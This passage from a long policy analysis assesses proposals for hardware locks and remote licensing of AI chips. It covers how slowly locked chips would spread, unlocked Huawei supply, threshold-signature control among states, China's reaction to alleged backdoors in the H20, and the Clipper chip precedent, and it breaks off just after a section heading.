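The estimate mentioned earlier was 18 months to four years for development, then about four more years for the locks to spread. Several papers give similar figures, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the figures go back to the team behind the CNAS report. Ansari credits the extra four years to those researchers, and Petrie cites them for an estimate of two to four years for a hardware lock. Aarne, who was on that team, also co-wrote the later estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with built-in guarantee processors.

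CNAS estimated how much work leading firms would have to do, and no chipmaker has announced starting that work. If one started in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and locked chips would then be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Missing a design deadline could add to this. Nvidia introduces a new generation of AI chips about every two years. It sold its first H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and its first B200s in the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimates. It recently started shipping the next generation, Rubin, and analysts expect Feynman in 2028. Engineers have to settle a chip's layout long before it goes on sale, and I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive* says it is nearly impossible to add security afterwards. In that article, Serge Leef, a manager at DARPA, the US defence research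 agency, said a modern chip took six to nine months to design and a secure version twice as long. His figures are several years old and cover chips in general, so an AI chip may well take longer. A lock that was ready in mid-2028 would probably miss Feynman and have to wait for its successor, around 2030.

Manufacturers also keep selling older chips for a while after a new generation comes out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the chip's first quarter on sale and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The older A100 outsold the H100 until spring 2023, and Nvidia still sold about 15,000 A100s at the end of that year. If the H100 had been the first locked chip, customers could have kept buying unlocked A100s for more than a year, unless a regulator had stopped the sales.

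### A model of the installed base

Suppose that every AI chip sold after a certain date has a lock, and that the world's total AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. After four years, the total is 39 times as large, and the old unlocked chips make up only a small part of it:

1 ÷ 2.5⁴ ≈ 2.6%

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) currently also puts growth at 2.5-fold a year, but for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not of all chips in use. An earlier Epoch AI estimate has the total computing power in use growing faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually settle at the same rate, because recent sales will make up most of it. For Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

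| Growth in total computing power per year | Unlocked share after four years |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 20% |
| 2.3-fold | 3.6% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.6% |
| 3.3-fold | 0.8% |

The top row represents a sharp slowdown. Growth in quarterly sales has already fallen from roughly sixfold a year in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Locks would spread more slowly if companies bought fewer chips.

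The 2.6% figure is a best case, because it assumes chipmakers switch to locked chips overnight. If locked chips made up 25% of new computing power in the first year, then 50%, 75% and 100% in the next three, unlocked chips would still account for 16% of the total after four years, and their combined computing power would be about six times what it was when the switch began. Epoch AI's history of Nvidia's chips is consistent with a gradual switch. An older generation tends to fall below half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction, partly because the company keeps selling it for much of that time.

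### A small share of a very large total

The unlocked share falls in the model because the total grows, but the old chips are still there. How many there are depends mostly on when the first locked chips go on sale. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and assuming growth of 2.5-fold a year:

20 million × 2.5²·⁵ ≈ 200 million unlocked by mid-2028

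20 million × 2.5⁵ ≈ 2 billion unlocked by the end of 2030

Shortages of electricity or money could well slow this growth, so the second number is especially uncertain. But if growth continued at this rate, there would be ten times as much unlocked computing power at the long end of CNAS's development estimate as at the short end. Even 200 million H100-equivalents could support nearly 7,000 training runs of 29,000 chips each at once. Four years later, they would be only 2.6% of the world's total but could still support the same number of runs.

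At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, 98% of the old chips would still work after four years. Companies would retire many of them anyway, because newer chips do more for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. After four years at that rate, a dollar buys about five times as much performance, so an H100 that cost $30,000 would have to sell for about $6,000 to compete with a new chip. The 29,000 chips would then cost $174 million instead of $870 million. Buyers who wanted to avoid the lock might pay more than that, which would give owners another reason to sell their old chips instead of scrapping them.

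### Could a firmware update lock the old chips?

A firmware update is the only proposed way to lock these chips without rebuilding or replacing them. Petrie's licensing firmware, which might be ready within a year, could use the same licence format as later hardware locks, so authorisers would only have to build the system for handling applications and signing licences once. CNAS would tie the digital licence to the terms of the export licence.

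As mentioned earlier, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. If all five had installed the update on every chip, the unlocked part of the 20 million H100-equivalents would have fallen to:

20 million × 0.29 = 5.8 million

That is still enough for 200 forbidden runs. It also includes most of the chips that supporters of the lock worry about, since a US court can already give orders to the five companies. The five don't use only Nvidia's chips, so Google, Amazon and other designers would each have to write a version for their own hardware and check that the hardware had the necessary security features.

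Honest owners would also have reasons to refuse the update. It adds a new way for a working cluster to stop, and owners would have to fetch licences for isolated sites and replace those lost in restarts. They would get nothing in return unless a government or manufacturer offered something.

Petrie thinks a law requiring the update could work where a government can pass one. The incentives of warranties and easier export approval would weaken over time, because warranties expire and owners who don't plan to buy more chips don't need export approval.

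An owner could also update only some of the chips. Someone with 60,000 chips could update 31,000, show the regulator the attestation reports from those, and not disclose the other 29,000. The regulator would need a good register of past sales to notice.

The security module in CNAS's design would remove the choice of whether to update by blocking any chip with out-of-date firmware, but the module has to be built into the hardware. A firmware update therefore seems worthwhile for exports and large cloud companies, but unlikely to reach the chips of a state already planning a forbidden run.

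### Better algorithms give old chips more value

Old chips become more useful as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers need about a sixth as much computation each year to reach the same level of capability. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take:

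10²⁶ ÷ 6⁴ ≈ 7.7 × 10²² operations

At the speed assumed earlier, 22 H100s could do that in 100 days. They would fit in three ordinary eight-chip servers.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after four years | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| Twofold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| Sixfold | 7.7 × 10²² | 22 |

The bottom row extrapolates a recent trend a long way, and some improvements may work only in large training runs. A small group might also struggle to reproduce a leading laboratory's methods and data. But even if training efficiency only doubles each year, the computing power needed for the forbidden run falls to a sixteenth of the original amount after four years.

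Anthropic's figures suggest that the trend matters at the frontier too. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Some of the company's 2026 models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a treaty with that limit wouldn't have covered them. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A state with few chips might therefore discover fewer improvements, but it could use those that others published.

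A state with only old chips could also build on other people's finished models. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on this. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that would take at most 290 chips running for 100 days. In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller one, which can reach similar abilities with much less computation. Once people have copied an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, nobody can withdraw it. The state might therefore start from a strong public model and skip most of the forbidden training run.

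Whether this defeats the purpose of a lock depends on what the lock is for. If the aim is to keep a rogue developer well behind the leaders, the old chips are less of a worry. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, although Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. At fivefold a year, frontier runs would be 625 times larger in four years, and no owner of old chips could match that. But if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, models trained on the old chips get closer to that level every year however far ahead the leaders are, so locks on new chips would only delay the danger.

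### Moving the threshold

A treaty could lower its threshold as methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that their expert panel use capability tests to decide when, so that it could reduce the limit each time a model matched the previous state of the art with less computation. They point out that the European Commission can already revise the AI Act's thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament. The panel would have to work quickly, because if methods improved sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ should fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year. If the panel took a year to agree, its limit would be six times too high by the time it took effect.

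Ansari cites Puri's warning that thresholds low enough to block attacks with miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. A cap built into the chip would be especially disruptive because it would stop harmless and dangerous jobs at the same point.

An on-off licence would keep working as algorithms improved, because it depends on how long a chip runs, not on how capable the resulting model is. A chip without a licence would stop whether the training run needed 29,000 chips or 22. But the authoriser's job would become much harder. If a forbidden run needs 29,000 chips, the authoriser can concentrate on the relatively few owners with clusters that large, but if it needs only 22, the authoriser has to consider any university department with three servers. Given the progress in distributed training, the chips may not be in the same building. CNAS would mainly put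 locks on data-centre chips, but it sees a possible use for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs if governments put those under export controls too.

### Chips from makers outside the scheme

So far, the model has included a lock on every new chip, but Huawei's chips presumably wouldn't have one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and together equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal about 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% given the uncertainty in the estimates.

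Huawei's output is probably closer to 2% of the world's new computing power. If makers outside the scheme kept that share, unlocked chips would make up about 4.5% of the total after four years instead of 2.6%. Their share would then level off near 2%.

But 880,000 H100-equivalents is a lot for one year's output, enough for about 30 training runs of 29,000 H100s each. The run would cost more on Huawei's chips, though not prohibitively so. The most powerful model, the Ascend 950DT, does about half the 8-bit arithmetic of an H100. Epoch AI assumes that it costs around $20,000. If the same ratio holds in training:

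29,000 × 2 = 58,000 chips

58,000 × $20,000 ≈ $1.2 billion

Huawei's software is also less mature, so the chips would probably spend more time idle. If they reached 30% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the run would need about 77,000 chips, costing $1.5 billion. On these figures, a state could avoid the lock for less than twice the price of 29,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and will reach 104,000 on 22 December. The larger figure is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which shows how far China trails in scale. But the chips already there could finish the forbidden run in about 36 days if they worked as efficiently as H100s. An American authoriser couldn't switch any of them off, because Huawei designed and owns them.

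China also has access to many other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The total includes legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A cloud company could cut off the rented chips, but the others would keep working.

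### Can developers train on Huawei's chips?

In December 2026, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Handling live traffic is inference, which is easier to move to a new kind of chip than training is. Huawei designed one version of the 950 for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, because that stage needs less memory bandwidth. DeepSeek's statement is good evidence that Huawei's chips work in a large commercial service, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained the model on them.

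There is less evidence on training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are "beginning to power training runs". Meituan, a Chinese technology company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, but says they could train on domestic ones at extra cost when they can't get Western ones. A state under threat of remote disablement would be in that position, so it seems safer to assume that China could carry out the forbidden run on its own chips.

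The biggest limit on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory after that, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. US export controls also keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. The share of the world's computing power that the lock covers would therefore depend on older export controls on memory and machinery.

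Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. On the timetable above, locked chips would become widespread only between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that the lock, which depends on chipmaking being concentrated, could arrive just as that concentration begins to decline. Forecasts for the 2030s are much less reliable, but a long development period would make this timing problem worse.

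### Would locks speed up the switch to such chips?

Buyers who dislike the lock might choose a chip without one. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of US policy proposals, argues similarly that broad export bans push demand towards foreign suppliers and give companies a reason to remove American parts from their designs. Ansari also describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let people get round them.

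Some buyers could switch to chips without the lock more cheaply than others. On Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, but the two offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Generating a chatbot's answers depends heavily on bandwidth, so a company that mainly ran chatbots might, in theory, pay little extra to avoid the lock. A developer training large models would lose much more by switching.

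The main argument on the other side is that Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. IFP, a US think tank, expects Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand, so it argues that American sales would add to China's computing power without doing much to slow its move to domestic chips. By the same reasoning, a lock that put off Chinese buyers wouldn't do much to speed up that move, because more orders wouldn't get Huawei more of the memory it needs to make chips. Locks might even slow the move if they replaced export bans, as CNAS hopes. A foreign company that had been barred from buying Nvidia chips would have less reason to turn to Huawei if it could buy them with a lock.

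IFP's argument seems stronger for the next few years because of the memory shortage. It will weaken as Chinese memory production grows, which Epoch AI expects to happen by about 2028. Huawei would then have more chips to sell, perhaps abroad as well, and the lack of an American lock could become a selling point. Guaranteed demand might also persuade investors to build more memory factories. Locks would probably give Huawei an opening if they were added to chips that customers could already buy freely, but they might take customers away from it if they replaced an export ban.

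### What every new generation would need

Chipmakers would have to rebuild the lock for each new design. Nvidia's H100 has one main piece of silicon, Blackwell joins two, Rubin moves the input and output circuits onto separate pieces, and Feynman will reportedly stack layers of logic vertically. Each change creates new routes for data, so auditors would have to check from scratch that the security blocks cover them all. Petrie suggests hiding some blocks in the logic layers of the memory stacks, where they are harder to reach. This would bring memory manufacturers into the scheme.

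Skipping even one generation would be very costly. If chipmakers sold unlocked chips for two years while total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, those chips would make up:

1 − (1 ÷ 2.5²) = 84%

of the world's computing power at the end of the two years. A delayed design, a weaker law or a successful lobbying campaign could therefore undo a decade of work. A manufacturer might well be tempted to skip the lock if Leef is right that security doubles the time it takes to design a chip.

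CNAS proposes giving chipmakers a commercial reason to keep improving their chips' security features. The US Commerce Department would promise them access to certain export markets if they built in specified features, and it could allow sales to riskier countries as those features improved. The promise would cost little public money, but its value to companies would depend on whether they believed later administrations would keep it.

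Every chip generation would also need its own inspection, because passing an audit in 2028 would provide little evidence about a 2030 chip with a different layout and possibly a different factory process. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined how someone could compromise a chip between its design and its manufacture. They found that no single technique gave enough protection and recommend several layers of checks. Petrie would want reviewers independent of the chipmakers, since a manufacturer's own priority may be to keep the lock cheap and avoid annoying its customers.

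A new generation is also a good opportunity to replace the authoriser's keys and signature schemes, in case the old ones have leaked or aged. But the authoriser has to keep the old private keys safe for as long as chips that depend on them are in use. With a separate set of keys for every 10,000 chips, as in the earlier example, Nvidia's 2026 output alone would need:

5.9 million ÷ 10,000 = 590 sets of keys

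If production stayed at that level and chips lasted five years, the authoriser would have to manage nearly 3,000 sets at once and sign licences for about 30 million chips. With six-day licences, that is about 58 signatures a second for locks in firmware, or 580,000 a second if each chip had 10,000 security blocks. Computers could handle either rate, but a long interruption in signing would stop the chips because their licences would expire.

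At some point, the authoriser would want to stop supporting old chips. If it stopped signing licences for a ten-year-old AI chip, it would make a working machine unusable, which Intel did not do when it wound down On Demand. The machine might belong to a hospital or a university in a poorer country that had bought it second-hand. If the authoriser issued permanent licences instead, the old chips would join those already in use without locks, and by then each could train a far more capable model than when it was new.

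## Who would hold the switch, and would other states accept it?

An authoriser that could retire a university's ten-year-old chips could also disable a foreign government's new ones by refusing to renew their licences. Buyers therefore have to consider who signs the licences now and who might sign them in five years.

### Four possible authorisers

The obvious candidates are the chipmaker, a single government, a group of states and an international body.

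| Authoriser | Who could abuse the power | Who could block a licence | What happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | The company, or the government whose laws it obeys | Either of them | The customer can sue or buy elsewhere |
| One government | Its leaders, for trade or foreign policy | That government alone | The buyer can appeal but has no vote |
| Group of states | A coalition big enough to block licences | Any coalition of that size | Chips stop unless enough members sign |
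| International body | Its staff, or the members who control its budget | Its director or board, depending on its rules | The board votes, and the losing side may leave |

Giving the switch to the chipmaker would be easiest, since Nvidia already signs the firmware on every H100. But the chipmaker would have commercial reasons to misuse it, such as letting the licenses on old chips lapse to push customers to buy new ones. Foreign buyers might also see little difference between Nvidia and the US government holding the switch, because Nvidia has to obey American law.

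If a single government held the switch, it could decide quickly and check each renewal against the original export licence, but the buyer would have no say. Ukraine was in roughly this position when its drones lost their Starshield connections in October 2026, and Ukrainian officials could only phone Washington and complain in public.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers several options for who could set the rules for FlexHEG devices, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. It acknowledges that a worldwide scheme for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". Its main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that it would be hard for any one of them to use the rules for its own political ends.

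An international body could have permanent staff who renewed licences under agreed rules, without a vote each time. Ansari describes Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But the IAEA can't switch off a reactor, so a body that licensed chips would have much more direct power than the IAEA has. FlexHEG's designers think it would be extremely difficult to find or create an organisation that all the major powers would trust with enforcement, so they want to leave as much of it as possible to a device that every side can examine.

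### Dividing a key among seven holders

A group of states could share control through a threshold signature. Each state would hold a share of one private key, and a set number of them would have to take part to sign. The chip would need only one public key to check the signature, just as if a single authoriser had signed.

The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. If the secret is where the line crosses the vertical axis, two people with one point each can find it together, but neither can find it alone. In the same way, it takes five points to fix a more complicated curve, so seven holders can each have a point on that curve and any five of them can act. In a threshold signature, the holders never assemble the whole key. Each uses its share to compute part of the signature, and anyone can combine five of those parts into the full signature.

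Suppose the seven holders are the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, China, India and Brazil, and that every licence needs signatures from five of them. China and India together can't block a licence, because the other five can sign without them. If Brazil joins them, the three can block one, because only four holders are left. The United States and its three allies can also block a licence, but they need a fifth holder to issue one.

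holders needed to block = 7 − 5 + 1 = 3

Under this scheme, a blocked decision turns chips off, whereas under most treaties it leaves things as they were. Any three of the seven holders could shut down every chip in the scheme by doing nothing.

| Signatures needed to issue a licence | Holders needed to block one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 |

With seven signatories, the number of signatures needed to grant a licence and the number of refusals needed to block one always add up to eight. Requiring more signatures therefore makes it harder for a cheating state to get a licence from its friends but easier for a hostile coalition to stop an honest state's chips, and no threshold solves both problems.

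Shared control helps against accidents if licences can be issued without every holder's signature. If each holder's signing system were out of action 1% of the time, and the failures were independent, a scheme with one holder would be unable to issue licences 1% of the time. A scheme that needed signatures from any five of seven holders would be unable to issue them about 0.003% of the time. If all seven had to sign, the figure would be nearly 7%, because a single failure would be enough to block a licence.

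The group could also use one key for routine renewals and another for changes to the rules. Renewing a licence might take two signatures, and changing a rule might take five. An honest owner would then lose the use of its chips only if six holders refused to sign, but a cheating state could keep its chips running with just two signatures, possibly including its own.

FlexHEG's fallback to a basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size, would reduce the damage from deadlock. For example, a hospital's few servers would keep running while its government argued with the other governments.

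### China and the H20

China's government has already accused Nvidia of selling chips with a remote switch. The chip was the H20, a less powerful model that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July, after which Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more.

About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and submit relevant materials, according to Tang (2025), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking; Foster and his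 colleagues had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier. TRT World (2025) reports that the regulator based the summons on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Its August blog post, quoted earlier, also rejected kill switches as a future policy. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the owner shouldn't be driving.

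The regulator's claim about maturity was exaggerated, at least on the public evidence. Engineers have shown a rudimentary location check on H100s, but no design for disabling AI chips through licences has reached a working chip. Still, Chinese officials could not easily confirm Nvidia's denial, because much of the company's firmware is closed. FlexHEG's designers want chipmakers to publish the code for components such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor, a small control processor inside its GPUs.

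### What China bought afterwards

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using H20s. Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025) says the guidance was strongest for government and national security work but wasn't an outright ban. Some companies had to explain why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, and whether they had found any security problems. Officials worried about remote shutdown, but they also wanted to build up China's own chip industry.

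*Nvidia reportedly halts production on its H20 AI chips* (Szkutak, 2025) relayed a report on 22 August that Nvidia had told its suppliers to stop work on the chip. Five days later, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received US licences but that it hadn't shipped any H20s under them. Beijing's warnings may not have been the only reason. The US government wanted 15% of the revenue, and Nvidia said the government still hadn't published a regulation to put that into effect (Fortune, 2025).

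In September the same regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders (Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025)). Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. The order was narrower than first reported. The Financial Times had written that it covered all of Nvidia's AI chips but later removed the word "all", as Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction.

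Beijing was still holding back large purchases more than a year later. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s, enough for about 20 of the 29,000-chip training runs, were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The article attributes the delay to reluctance to depend on US technology and doesn't mention backdoors. On 17 November, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

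It is hard to say how much of this was about security. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, which they would hardly have done if they expected someone to switch them off. But officials reportedly wanted companies to train models on the H200s they got and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. A government worried about a foreign switch might well make that choice, because disabling training chips would delay a new model, while disabling inference chips would stop services that people use every day. The policy would also help Chinese chipmakers, whose products are easier to use for inference than for training.

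Chinese officials needed only an allegation of a remote off switch to warn against an Nvidia chip that Washington had just cleared for sale, whether or not they believed it. If the chip really had a switch, Beijing would have a much stronger argument, and Nvidia could no longer deny that the switch existed.

### Why a switch would be a target

An enemy that wants to stop a country's AI chips now has to attack its data centres one by one. If all the chips needed licences from the same authoriser, the enemy could attack the authoriser instead. It could keep the licence servers offline until the owners' licences expired, or threaten the officials who run the servers. If it stole the manufacturer's firmware key, it could sign an update that stopped every chip that installed it.

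Someone who stole the authoriser's own key could issue licences but couldn't prevent the authoriser from doing the same, so no chip would stop immediately. But if the matching public key is in the firmware, the authoriser would have to replace it on every chip to invalidate the stolen key, and honest owners who missed the deadline would lose their licences.

An accident could do similar damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting hospitals, banks and airlines. FlexHEG's three-month update rule would make a bad update harder to avoid, because an owner who kept refusing it would lose the chip anyway. But owners could use the three months to test the update on a few chips first.

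Nvidia also lists many places where its GPUs work, including MRI machines and air-traffic radar. A lock limited to AI chips in data centres would leave most of those devices alone. It could still reach a hospital or a bank through the cloud company that runs its software. Suppose such a company has 29,000 chips on six-day licences that expire at different times. If the licence service failed for one day and the company had no spares:

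29,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 4,800 chips would stop

If the authoriser couldn't sign new licences, all of the cloud company's chips would have stopped after six days. The company couldn't simply rent replacements, because every other customer of the same authoriser would be in the same position. This kind of failure doesn't exist today, but a bad firmware update is already a danger because Nvidia can sign one.

### The Clipper chip

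Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could listen in. Two federal agencies each held half of every key, an early version of shared control. Nvidia argues that the chip had fundamental flaws, created central points of weakness and destroyed users' confidence.

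The best-known flaw involved a data field that each call carried and that investigators needed to recover the key. A 16-bit checksum was meant to stop users from tampering with the field, but in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try fake fields until one happened to pass. There are only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible checksums, so a computer could find a match fairly quickly. The user then had strong encryption that the government couldn't read. The flaw let the people the government wanted to watch escape surveillance, but it didn't let criminals listen to innocent people. It is relevant to chip licences because an owner planning a forbidden training run would also want to escape oversight.

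Unlike Clipper's keys, which could be used to decrypt private conversations, a digital licence key can only be used to sign permission for a chip to run, not to read its memory. Foreign customers had little reason to buy Clipper encryption chips when the US government held the keys, and the government gave up on Clipper within a few years. They could still resist chips that only the US government can license, even though the licence key would not expose their data.

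### How supporters could answer

Clipper's encryption algorithm was secret, but FlexHEG's designers would let every side audit their system. This answers Nvidia's complaint about secret backdoors, since a buyer would know about the lock and agree to it in the contract. It doesn't fully answer the parking-brake comparison, because someone else could still disable the chips against the buyer's wishes.

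Inspecting an open design also reveals little about the rules that later updates could add. Dalrymple's original plan for FlexHEG would have prevented later updates from adding a backdoor or forcing the device to report to an authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would need a precise definition of "backdoor" and a permanent layer of firmware that applied it without mistakes. Nobody can update Petrie's hard-wired security blocks, which avoids the problem but also prevents repairs.

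The limits on what a licence check can reveal are more reassuring. A request under Petrie's firmware scheme needs the chip's ID and perhaps an attestation report, neither of which contains patients' records or a model's parameters. The requests do reveal how many chips an owner is running and how steadily. A bank probably wouldn't mind, but an intelligence agency would object strongly if a foreign official could count 29,000 renewals every six days.

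Spare licences would protect owners against a failure at the authoriser. With five spare six-day licences per chip, the cloud company could get through a month without contact. The same spares would let a forbidden run continue for a month after the authoriser stopped issuing licences, nearly a third of the run's 100 days. The authoriser could give hospitals more spares than AI developers, but developers would then have a good reason to pose as hospitals.

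Spare licences are also less useful with the security blocks, which need new licences after every power cut. If the data centre lost power while the authoriser was unable to issue licences, the chips would stay off no matter how many licences the owner had already used or saved.

### What a buyer would get in return

The most likely benefit is access to better chips, which Chinese companies want. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, according to AsiaOne. That was about three times the price a year earlier, an increase of roughly 500,000 yuan per chip. Many buyers would probably accept a licence check to avoid paying that much more. But the companies don't have the final say, and Beijing has shown it will turn away chips they want.

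Countries without a chip industry have fewer choices. A cloud company in Malaysia, which now needs a US export licence for advanced chips, might accept a lock if it brought faster approval. Malaysia's government would then have to trust Washington not to use the lock in a later trade dispute. It might decide that avoiding this risk was worth paying more for unlocked chips, which Huawei would gladly supply once it had enough to sell.

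A buyer might also get access to the most capable AI models. FlexHEG's designers suggest an arrangement in which a leading developer would put its model on protected chips in another country. The host government could use the model privately and the developer couldn't withdraw it, while the enclosure would stop the host from copying the model or removing its safeguards. But if the chips needed regular licences, the authoriser could end the host's access by letting the licences expire.

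### One-sided and mutual locks

A lock only on exported chips would leave the exporter's own chips unrestricted. The buyer would bear all the risk of the lock being abused and get no assurance about what American companies were training. A treaty that put the same lock on everyone's chips would provide that assurance.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues made a simple model of when states would stay in such an agreement. It is stable under three conditions: a state that broke the agreement would have at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, racing carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning is less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. A rough calculation shows why those numbers go together. If the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, a state that breaks the agreement can expect:

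0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

That is about the same as the 1 it would get by staying. The result depends on how governments rate the danger. A leader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, or that winning would be worth three times as much as the present balance, would do better to cheat. The 75% limit also assumes that the other states would discover the cheating quickly, which they might do through verification alone.

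Mutual locks would be easier for China to accept than American ones, but much harder for the United States to accept, because it has most of the world's AI computing power. Under the five-of-seven scheme, China, India and Brazil could together shut down all of that power by refusing to sign. Members of Congress have been careful not to order a kill switch even for exported chips, so they seem unlikely to accept one at home that foreign governments control.

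The states could reduce the temptation to target an enemy by issuing one licence that covers every chip in the world. A government that blocked the licence would then stop its own chips too. But the states could no longer stop one cheating state without stopping everybody, which was the purpose of the switch.

Some members could leave more easily than others. A state that can make AI chips could gradually withdraw by producing unlocked ones, while a state that can't, such as Brazil, would have to keep its locked chips or find another supplier. FlexHEG's designers recognise that states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and that such rules might be less stable than an agreement based mainly on verification. Devices set up only to verify claims would give no government a new way to coerce another.

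They also suggest a binding commitment, which lies between verification and a switch. A chip's owner chooses a rule and can't remove it for a fixed period, and others can check that it is in place. For example, the United States and China could each bar their own chips from training runs above 10²⁶ operations for a year. Neither could turn off the chips used in the other's hospitals, and neither would need permission to keep its own chips running. If one side refused to renew, the other would know when the limit would end but couldn't extend it.

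## Could switching off chips take the place of force?

If a state broke its promise to stay below a training limit, other governments would have to decide how to stop it. Suppose the state uses the 29,000 chips from the earlier example, every chip has a working lock, and an authoriser outside the country signs the licences. Even under these favourable assumptions, the training run would continue for some time after it was discovered.

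### From discovery to shutdown

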